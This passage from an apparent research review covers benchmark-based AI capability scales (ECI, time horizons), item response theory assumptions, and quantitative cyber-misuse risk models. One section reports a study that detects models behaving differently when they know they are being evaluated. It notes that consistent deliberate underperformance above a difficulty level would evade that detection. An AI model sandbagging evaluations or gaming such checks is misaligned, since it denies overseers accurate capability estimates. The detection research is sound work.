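| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
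| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The slope is the number of logits per ECI point. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML (e^0.8) and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI (e^2.1). An analyst therefore needs a task's difficulty and slope, as well as two models' ECI values, to work out how much more often the better model will succeed at that task.

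A benchmark's slope also affects how precisely it measures ability and over what range. For scores near 50%, an error of 5 percentage points corresponds to 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 1 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore more precise, but over a narrower range. At an ECI of 174, the formula predicts a score of more than 99% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached that level in November 2026, a record according to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on the index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extending that trend to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval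 of 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the interval.

Whether progress has sped up depends partly on the scale, because stretching its upper end would turn steady growth into acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which uses a different kind of scale, in October 2024. Since both measures sped up, the S-curve alone is less likely to have produced the change, although the two estimates of its size differ a lot.

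### What benchmark averages leave out

The ECI uses whole-benchmark scores because results for individual items are often unavailable. It can therefore cover many more benchmarks than most item-level studies, but it loses some of the properties that make item response theory attractive.

Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty. This doubles the benchmark's weight in the fit without adding any new answers, because each model now has two scores from it instead of one. The Bayesian version has the same weakness, and the split would probably also narrow its intervals, since the two halves would count as separate evidence. The split would not change a fit to single items, because the log-likelihood is a sum over items and doesn't depend on which benchmark they belong to.

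The problem arises even if nobody splits a benchmark. Four similar mathematics benchmarks count mathematics four times, and a benchmark with 16,000 questions can count no more than one with 50. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI's measure of general capability therefore depends partly on which benchmarks people chose to build and which results were available.

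An average also hides how difficulty varies within a benchmark. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have a difficulty of −2 and half 2, all with a discrimination of 1. A language model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on average, and one with an ability of 1 scores 61%. If all the items had a difficulty of 0, the second model would score 73%. The mixed benchmark has a shallower slope, even though its items discriminate just as well. A benchmark's slope therefore can't be used as the discrimination of a typical task in it.

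### Hard new benchmarks and changing scores

Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest very hard benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

When even the best model scores near zero on a benchmark, a least-squares fit strongly penalizes difficulty estimates that are too low but barely penalizes ones that are too high. Suppose the best model so far scores 2% on a new benchmark. A difficulty low enough that the formula predicts 20% gives a squared error of 0.032, while one high enough that the formula predicts 0% gives a squared error of only 0.0004.

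Not knowing the benchmark's slope adds to the uncertainty. If the model that scored 2% has an ECI of 150, the benchmark's difficulty is 169 with ARC-AGI's slope and 199 with WeirdML's, and one low score isn't enough to tell which is right. Once stronger models score in the middle of the range, the estimated difficulty can fall a lot. The estimated capability of every model scored on that benchmark may then change too, so the highest ECI values are the most provisional.

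A model's ECI score can change after it is published. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, but by November Epoch AI listed it at 169. Three points are about two and a half months of progress at the current pace, and half of the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend line. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in one Epoch AI dataset to 153.1 in the September data. A model's score can change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks or new results, including results for other models. Soon after the index launched, an Epoch AI author wrote in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the rough plan was to keep the anchors at 130 and 150 as benchmarks were added. Under that plan, only the two anchor models have fixed scores, so an analyst should compare values only within one release of the index.

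Estimated growth rates depend less on the choice of benchmarks than single scores do. Ho and colleagues refitted their index to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and 95% of the estimated rates of progress fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers publicly report results with other benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random groupings often produced a difference that large. Random selections from an existing list can't show how the results would change if the index included a kind of task missing from that list.

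### Human groups on the scale

An ECI of 174 is hard to interpret by itself. Epoch AI's website helps by converting ECI scores back into expected scores on familiar benchmarks. Placing people on the same scale can also help.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* entered groups of people into the original index as if they were language models, using human scores from the literature. The table shows the results on that index's scale. GPT-5 scored 2.81 in this refit, compared with 2.65 in the original paper.

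| Group | Capability | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 35%, ScienceQA 88% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 22%, GSM8K 97%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 70% and 81%, MMLU 90% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH Level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% |

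The order is sensible, but the evidence for it is very thin. The "top performer" combines a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the best player on GeoBench, an image-based geography test. The generalists' 40% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, comes from one computer science student. The benchmark's authors estimated the experts' MMLU score, and the committee's result on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projected that language models would reach the top performer's level of 4.53 around October 2027, but the projection's 95% interval of ten months leaves out the uncertainty in that level.

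These results also depend on removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, which their makers designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The puzzles got high difficulty estimates because language models failed them, so ordinary people, who solve them easily, got exceptionally high ability estimates. Ordinary people also had no scores on the hard technical benchmarks, which could have lowered those estimates. When the researchers filled in perfect scores for experts on tests that average people nearly always pass, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Missing data explain part of the failure, but linking benchmarks through shared test-takers also assumes that each benchmark is equally difficult for everyone, and these puzzles are harder for language models than for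 people.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the same organisation, presents the four-axis version described earlier, which can keep the puzzles. By its estimates, the best models passed every human group on scientific knowledge some time ago. On WMDP Chemistry, part of a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, domain experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. The researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. They estimate that the best models were at about the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks in late August 2026, based on only a handful of human measurements.

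A human label on the scale therefore describes a model's test results and doesn't show that the model can do a person's job. Hong tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses people to set the difficulty of the tasks instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues took a set of mostly software tasks and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. The logarithm of that time, t, serves as the task's difficulty. For each language model they then fitted a logistic curve:

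P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and β is the number of logits by which its chance of success falls when a task takes people twice as long. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

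Time-horizon estimates fit a separate slope for each language model, rather than for each item as in the two-parameter model. Two language models' curves can therefore cross, and the one with the longer 50% horizon can have the shorter 80% horizon. Anyone who uses time horizons to estimate harm has to decide which level of reliability an attacker needs.

The time horizon and the ECI have moved closely together in past models, but the time horizon has clear advantages. Its unit doesn't depend on which other language models took the test, a doubling has a plain meaning, and, unlike the ECI, it can be interpreted without a reference model.

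Using human completion times to measure difficulty relies on the strong assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for language models. Some tasks take people hours because they are tedious, but a model may finish them immediately, and models fail some tasks that take a person a minute. These exceptions make the curve relating success to task time shallower. The times also depend on who does the work, since an expert who knows the code may need a fraction of the time that an equally skilled newcomer does.

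The measure also saturates, like any test with a hardest item. When METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it got about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its set of tasks was nearly saturated. We would expect such a wide interval from the formula. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon is 42 hours if β = 1 and 79 hours if β = 0.6. The results on the 16-hour tasks fit both curves equally well, so we would need longer tasks to tell which is right.

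Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 in the September data, roughly 19 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The leading models of late 2026 have almost certainly reached the ceiling of the tasks METR was using in February, so a horizon estimated from those tasks is best read as a lower bound. Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing people on a month-long task means paying each of them for a month's work.

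## When do language models break the method's assumptions?

The scales described so far assume that a language model has a single ability, that its answers are independent once that ability is known, and that an item is equally difficult for every test-taker of the same ability. Calibration also treats each language model as a separate test-taker. Language models can violate all four assumptions, and each violation affects θ or its standard error differently.

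### Answers that depend on one another

Questions written from one template can depend on one another, as questions about a shared reading passage do. Leaked test data has a similar effect, because a model that solves one leaked question it would otherwise have missed will probably solve the others too.

Yen's Q3 is the usual check for such dependence. Each answer has a residual, which is the score (1 or 0) minus the predicted chance of success. If a model has a predicted 70% chance of solving an item, the residual is 0.3 when it succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across test-takers. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a science test for students, flagged pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 or below −0.20. One pair reached 0.51 because the second question built on the first. The researchers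 merged such pairs into single items with partial credit.

Dependence between items makes a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, all equally informative, and residuals within a passage correlate at 0.3. The variance of the total score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the items were independent. The true standard error of θ is about 1.5 times the reported one, and the 100 items give only about as much information as 45 independent ones. Dependence can also bias the estimate of θ, because the extra correlation within a cluster may inflate the discrimination estimates in the two-parameter model and give those items too much weight.

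The best evidence that this problem is small comes from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which calculated Q3 for five benchmarks taken by thousands of language models. The average was between 0.002 and 0.011, and only 0.2% to 2.1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20. The low average is weak evidence, because fitting chooses each model's θ so that its weighted residuals roughly cancel, which keeps the average near zero whether or not items depend on each other. The share of pairs above 0.20 is more informative. It is low, but the ARC science benchmark had 839 items and 1.1% of pairs above 0.20, so each item would still be in about nine such pairs on average.

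Hardy and colleagues found correlations between items that none of their six structures of ability could explain. Testing for dependence requires care when there are few test-takers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) had only 48 responses per prompt, too few for an unbiased Q3. It therefore simulated data with no dependence, analysed them in the same way, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of simulated pairs exceeded. Chen and colleagues add that a flagged pair isn't necessarily the source of the problem, since the usual tests check whether the whole fitted model holds.

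Dependence can also come from the way an evaluator scores the answers. Luo and colleagues, whose map grouped items by their correct answer, ran a further experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items. With the same prompt, the grouping was stronger when they compared the probabilities of option labels, such as A and B, than when they compared the probabilities of the options' full text. They tried to correct for this by adding a term for each model's results on items with each correct label, but the correlation between the label-based ranking of 17 models and the text-based ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.88. So changing the scoring method seems safer than adjusting θ afterwards.

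### Test-takers that are related

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look too precise and biases them towards the dominant model families. In their data, differences between the contributors who submitted models accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for differences in architecture.

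Models from different developers make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models that shared a provider or architecture, and among more accurate models in general.

Some of this agreement doesn't harm calibration, because it arises when the same questions are hard for every model, and the difficulty parameter already accounts for that. Mistakes that some models share and equally able ones don't make do harm calibration. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculated that 17 models that process images and text had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. That figure is too pessimistic for item response theory because it comes from raw correlations between models' results, which are high partly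 because of shared question difficulty.

The evidence is mixed on how much models in the same family share beyond this. In *Hidden Clones*, results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested about 15 small models on questions that require rough numerical estimates, and found no distinguishable difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

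If calibration uses 100 language models in 20 families of five, and residuals correlate at 0.5 within a family, the effective number of test-takers is 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33. The standard error of a typical item's difficulty rises from about 0.22 to 0.38 logits, and adding items doesn't reduce it. A dominant family can also distort the difficulties themselves. If Qwen models do unusually badly on certain items, those items get high difficulties, and a model from another family that is tested mostly on those items will get too high a θ. Analysts can check for both effects by resampling whole families or by leaving one out.

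*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* did the latter with 321 models from the Mixtral family. Predictions of their percent correct on the ARC questions were off by about 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with just over 3 points for models chosen at random. Ability estimates from short tests were about as close to those from the full item bank as they were for the randomly chosen models. But both estimates use the same item parameters, so comparing them can't reveal errors in those parameters. Errors in ability were 31% to 50% larger for models released after the calibration group than for randomly chosen models.

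### Items that favour some test-takers

An item shows differential item functioning when it is easier for one group than for equally able members of another. In the Rasch model, if an item is δ logits easier for a language model than its difficulty b implies, the log-odds of success are θ − b + δ, where θ is the language model's ability. On a test of equally informative items, the error in estimated ability is roughly the average of δ over all the items, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. If leaks make 30% of the items 1 logit easier, the estimate will be about 0.3 logits too high.

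Translation can greatly change the difficulty of test items. In the study mentioned earlier, Dhar and colleagues compared language versions of a test rather than groups of models. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the other items for shifts in difficulty. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, 48% of the tested items became significantly easier or harder in translation, and the average shift was 1.14 logits. On Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits.

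Estimation error is too small to explain these shifts. With the study's 100 or so models, it would shift items of medium difficulty by only about 0.25 logits on average. The percentages leave out the anchors, though. If no anchor shifted, the share for all of MGSM would be 36%.

Rankings of language models were much more consistent across languages than item parameters were. When the researchers used the Rasch model to select half of the MGSM items in one language and then ranked language models in another, the median correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.95. On Global MMLU it was 0.88, and it fell to 0.78 when they selected items with the two-parameter model. Discrimination was the least stable item parameter. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement across languages on MGSM was 0.19, compared with 0.53 for difficulty. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters,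 so the results might differ for larger ones.

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on questions of local culture in both English and the local language. Using Chinese instead of English helped models built in China 0.79 logits more than it helped other models. For Arabic and models from the United Arab Emirates, the difference was 0.94 logits. Zhang and colleagues assume that translation doesn't change an item's difficulty, which Dhar and colleagues' results contradict. The comparison between groups still holds, because a change in difficulty that is the same for every model doesn't affect it.

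Leaked questions are another case of differential item functioning, but nobody outside the developers knows which models have seen them. Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release doesn't isolate the effect of leaks, because newer models are also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' scores on each question with their scores on a paraphrase of it. A model that has memorised the published wording should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do equally well on both. The main finding, given in the title, is reassuring for anyone choosing between models. But a harm estimate depends on how capable a model is, and inflated scores overstate that even when the order stays the same.

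Training on a benchmark's format is harder to detect. If a developer trains a model on many similar questions, every item, including the anchors, may become easier for it by about the same amount, so θ rises and no item stands out. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which gives every model practice at the task before testing it. The result depends on the practice material, which may not match the test. For example, MMLU's official training set focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper therefore proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

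### The setup is part of the test-taker

An ability estimate applies only to the setup that produced it, including how much the model may write before answering. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on logic problems of increasing size. When the model had to answer directly, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or to zero. When it could work through the problems in writing, it did much better, although its accuracy still declined on some types. No single θ therefore describes DeepSeek V3 in both conditions. DeepSeek R1, a related model trained to reason at length, stayed close to perfect.

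One approach is to estimate the contribution of the setup separately. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this for coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, meaning its tools, system prompts and often a system for retrieving information:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θₘ + θₛ − b

Here θₘ is the language model's ability and θₛ is the scaffold's. The same models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards, even where the combinations differ, so the formula can link those leaderboards and predict results for untested combinations. It assumes that a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, switching to a scaffold that is 0.8 logits better would raise that chance to 69%, whichever model it is. A scaffold designed around one model's habits would violate this assumption by helping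 that model more than others.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that tests of a bare language model reveal much about an agent built on it, though it describes its own evidence against the assumption as preliminary. Until someone settles the question, a harm estimate needs the θ of the setup an attacker would use, which may be better than the evaluator's setup.

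Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a provider may have changed the system behind a model without changing the model's name. After two months, one service's marks had changed on 34% of TruthfulQA items, while the researchers expected 2% from resampling. Marks on this benchmark often change between ordinary repeat runs, so the result points to a hidden change only if that service is normally much more consistent.

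### Rankings and percent correct

Percent correct has most of these problems too. Leaked answers raise it, its usual standard error assumes independent answers, and it changes with the prompt and tools. A percentage alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, whereas a fitted item response model produces residuals that an analyst can check. That is a good reason to fit one, but θ isn't always more accurate than percent correct. A leaked item with high discrimination, for example, affects θ more than it affects percent correct.

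Rankings can be stable overall but change greatly at the top. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order with an ordering by general ability, after accounting for contributors, model size and type of training. The rank correlation was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% remained in the top 1%. Some of this change must reflect the difference between general ability and an average over six benchmarks, rather than faults in the leaderboard. Even so, the overall stability gives little reason to trust the ranking of the most capable models.

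### Answer patterns that should not be believed

Person-fit statistics measure how likely a language model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The most common one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the model's row of answers, l:

l_z = (l − E) / SD

E and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood that the item response model predicts for a test-taker of that ability. A strongly negative value means the pattern is improbable.

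Suppose a test has five easy items (b = −2) and five hard ones (b = 2), all with a = 1. Each language model in the table solves five items, so each has an estimated ability of 0, and E is −3.7 with an SD of 2.0.

| Easy items solved | Hard items solved | Log-likelihood | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | −9.3 | −2.7 |

The last model failed two items it had an 88% chance of solving and solved two it had a 12% chance of solving. Neither percent correct nor θ distinguishes it from the first model.

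Testing organisations use person-fit statistics such as l_z to look for fraud. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that when l_z is computed from the same answers as the ability estimate, it does not follow the standard normal distribution that some users had assumed. The cutoff for flagging a test-taker therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the l_z values of ordinary test-takers.

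Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect language models that behave differently under evaluation. They used a system prompt to tell each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item (uniform), only to the type of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). The test used 196 HarmBench items, on which a higher θ means more refusals, so added caution makes a model look safer. The researchers set the cutoff at −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models, rather than at the −1.28 implied by a standard normal distribution.

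At that 10% false-positive rate, l_z flagged 90% of targeted runs and 97% of triggered runs, but only 35% of uniform runs, with about 30 runs of each kind. The low rate for uniform runs makes sense, because a model that is more cautious about everything gives the same answers as a model that is naturally stricter. But its θ changes, by a median of 1.69 logits, so the researchers estimated ability again from 40 items and compared it with the model's earlier estimate. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind.

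A flag alone is weak evidence. If 10 models in 1,000 were behaving selectively, a test with these rates would flag about nine of them, along with 99 of the 990 honest ones. Adding the second check can only increase false alarms. Unusual patterns also have innocent causes. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, found that weak models were often flagged for solving several very hard items, and attributed this mainly to sensitivity to question format. A flag is a reason to inspect the answers before using the score.

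The comparison with an earlier θ also requires an earlier test in which the model answered honestly, and there is none if the model has behaved differently when tested ever since its release. l_z doesn't help if a model imitates a weaker one well. A model that deliberately fails every item above a certain difficulty and solves the rest has an unusually regular response pattern, which gives it a high l_z and a low θ.

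Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models prompted to exaggerate their caution, and they acknowledge that models trained to do so might be harder to detect. A model that hides a dangerous skill is a greater concern for harm estimates. The same statistics apply to a capability test, but the detection rates could be quite different.

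## What measure of capability do current AI risk models use?

Analysts estimating the harm from a new language model must choose which evaluation result to use. In the most detailed published risk models, which cover AI-assisted cyberattacks, the risk indicator is the hardest benchmark task that a language model can solve, rather than percent correct or latent ability.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

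SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published these models in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

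If 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 20%, the expected damage would more than double, to $207 million a year.

To estimate the probability of a successful attack, the researchers divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply these chances. They first set every factor at its level without AI, then ask how it would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a language model of a given capability.

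To measure that capability, Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that a single task could represent everything a model can do. They also wanted a benchmark that was realistic, credible, scored by fixed rules and not yet saturated. They chose Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Each factor depends on only one of these benchmarks. Neither tests skills such as persuasion, so the estimates for factors that involve those skills rely on extrapolation.

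No data connect benchmark results to these factors, so the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate them, and nine took part. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert estimated each of the ten factors five times, once for each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, assuming that attackers had a language model that could solve that task and every easier one. Each time, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again.

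The researchers combined the answers by fitting a distribution to each estimate and drawing random values from it. Each draw used a single expert's answers for all the factors, so disagreement between experts widens the final distribution instead of being averaged out. For the other eight scenarios, they replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists.

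In an earlier, smaller pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) linked one benchmark to one factor. They gave experts information from Cybench and asked them for probability estimates. They judged the method promising but saw room for improvement.

### How a percentage becomes a "hardest task"

Developers usually report the percentage of tasks that a model solved. To convert this figure, SaferAI's researchers had to rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench they used the time that the fastest human team took on each task, although they note that some tasks take long only because they are tedious. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways and merged the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each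 list. A cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks as a check.

For Cybench, the main conversion treats the percentage as a position in the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20. The researchers assumed that it would fail the five tasks Anthropic left out, for a total of 20 out of 42, and treated it as able to solve the 20 easiest. The experts hadn't considered the 20th task, so the researchers used the 11th, the hardest task below it that the experts had considered.

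Two other conversions, based on separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, led to the same level for the human estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than Murray and colleagues suggest, because the human experts considered only the 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th tasks. Every model whose hardest task lies between the 11th and the 23rd gets the same harm estimate, so a rise from 26% to 55% correct would not change it.

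For BountyBench, the researchers had results for individual tasks and used a different rule:

1. Add up the ranks of the tasks that the model solved.
2. Add up the ranks from 1 upwards, for as long as the total stays within that sum.
3. Treat the last rank reached as the hardest task that the model can solve.

The best system the risk model's developers knew of, a coding agent running OpenAI's o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the risk model assumes that AI can solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks. The Cybench rule would have placed it at the 5th task, because it had solved five.

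The next step also seems to contain a mistake. The human experts considered the tasks ranked 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47, so the hardest of these within the first 14 is the 3rd. The researchers used the 16th because their text gives its rank as 13. The 13th task is a different flaw in the same software, which may explain the mix-up. If so, the human-based estimate for the AI of late 2025 is too high under the method's rule. Giving the agent three attempts at each task raises the estimate further, while the lack of public results for newer models lowers it.

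The conversion is awkward because a language model doesn't solve tasks in the order of the ranking, as it would if every item's curve were a vertical step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and they suggest latent factors as a solution to a related problem, which is that each factor depends on a single benchmark. If a factor depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, experts would have to judge 25 combinations. If it depended on three, they would have to judge 125. A latent factor could summarise all the benchmarks in one number.

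Models have since come close to the maximum score on Cybench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) puts the best result at about 93%, which corresponds to the 39th of 42 tasks. That task is harder than any the experts considered, so any stronger model would get the same value for every factor that depends on Cybench.

### What the experts' estimates showed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. Some of this is probably real uncertainty about what a model that solves very hard tasks could do outside a test. Some may be arithmetic, because probabilities are capped at 100% and the number of attackers isn't. If experts differ by a constant percentage, their answers also spread further apart as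 the estimates get larger.

Some of the experts pointed out a deeper problem with a single ranking, which is that an easier task may be better evidence about a given step of an attack than a harder one, because it resembles that step more closely. Many doubted that hacking tasks reveal anything about ransom negotiation. According to one explanation from the discussion, models that were good at coding were usually good at negotiating too when most of their abilities came from pre-training on text. Reinforcement learning on technical tasks has since weakened that link. If this is right, conditioning on a general θ would not solve the problem.

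The estimated effect of AI rose more steeply across BountyBench tasks than across Cybench tasks. The researchers can't tell whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors it was used to estimate or because its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. Putting both benchmarks' tasks on one difficulty scale, using the linking methods described earlier, would help distinguish these explanations.

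The simulated experts came within 6% of the human probabilities on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a model able to solve a harder task would help less than one able to solve only an easier task. This is contradictory because the first model can by definition solve both tasks. Errors in the ranking of tasks may partly explain this. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

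### Should experts judge the outcome directly?

The main dispute about this method is whether to split the estimate of harm into separate factors at all. One critic suspects that cybersecurity experts would predict the damage better if researchers gave them a full description of the model and asked for the total directly, since benchmark scores leave out much of what testers know. Multiplying separate factors also misses the connections between them. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total can allow for both. On this view, agreement among experts on narrow questions does little to support the method, because they might still reject how it combines their answers.

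SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that an explicit structure exposes disagreement. If two experts give different totals, they may disagree about the facts or have imagined different attacks. A total doesn't show which step accounts for the extra harm. The researchers concede that two benchmarks are too few, that their models treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed, and that they don't know whether better answers to narrow questions lead to a better total. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to check the other.

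The critic's objections are strong when experts can examine a single model. But a direct judgment applies only to that model, so the experts have to meet again for the next one. Analysts can reuse a mapping from a score to harm as long as the score captures what matters, so the choice of score is more important for SaferAI's method than for the critic's alternative.

Experts can also estimate the likelihood of an outcome directly, assuming a given level of capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also predicted how that risk would change if language models achieved certain evaluation results.

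*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, combines the two approaches. It divides the risk from data-damaging worms into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. GovAI also asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to estimate the overall outcome if AI made a rare and powerful kind of software exploit widely available. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage per year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI notes that the survey took place in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos.

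GovAI's conditions describe what people could do with AI, for example that a quarter of moderately skilled actors could develop such exploits. Such conditions are easier to connect with damage than benchmark scores are, but harder to connect with an evaluation. An analyst needs a second estimate to convert test results into the share of actors who would succeed. SaferAI's experts had to make both estimates at once in their heads.

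An uplift study, which compares people working with and without AI, could measure that share more directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes estimates of biological risk by Righetti and Halstead that start from hypothetical results of such studies. But uplift studies are expensive and can cover only existing models, whereas experts can also say what they expect from a future model that solves a given benchmark task.

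### A simulated network as the indicator

Anterola and colleagues keep the basic structure of SaferAI's formula but exclude Cybench because it is saturated. Their main indicator is how often a model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With a budget of 100 million tokens per run, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The researchers use these success rates as estimates of the probability of success, which is in effect percent correct on a test with one very long item. They acknowledge that this indicator doesn't directly measure success against real companies, and they chose many of the other numbers in their harm model themselves.

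A completion rate also discards most of the information in the test, because a run that gets through 31 steps counts the same as one that fails at the first. A partial-credit version of the item response model could use the intermediate steps. The researchers cite Epoch AI's cyber index, which is a latent scale, but only to argue that the abilities to write exploits and to find flaws improve at different rates. They don't use the index in their harm estimate.

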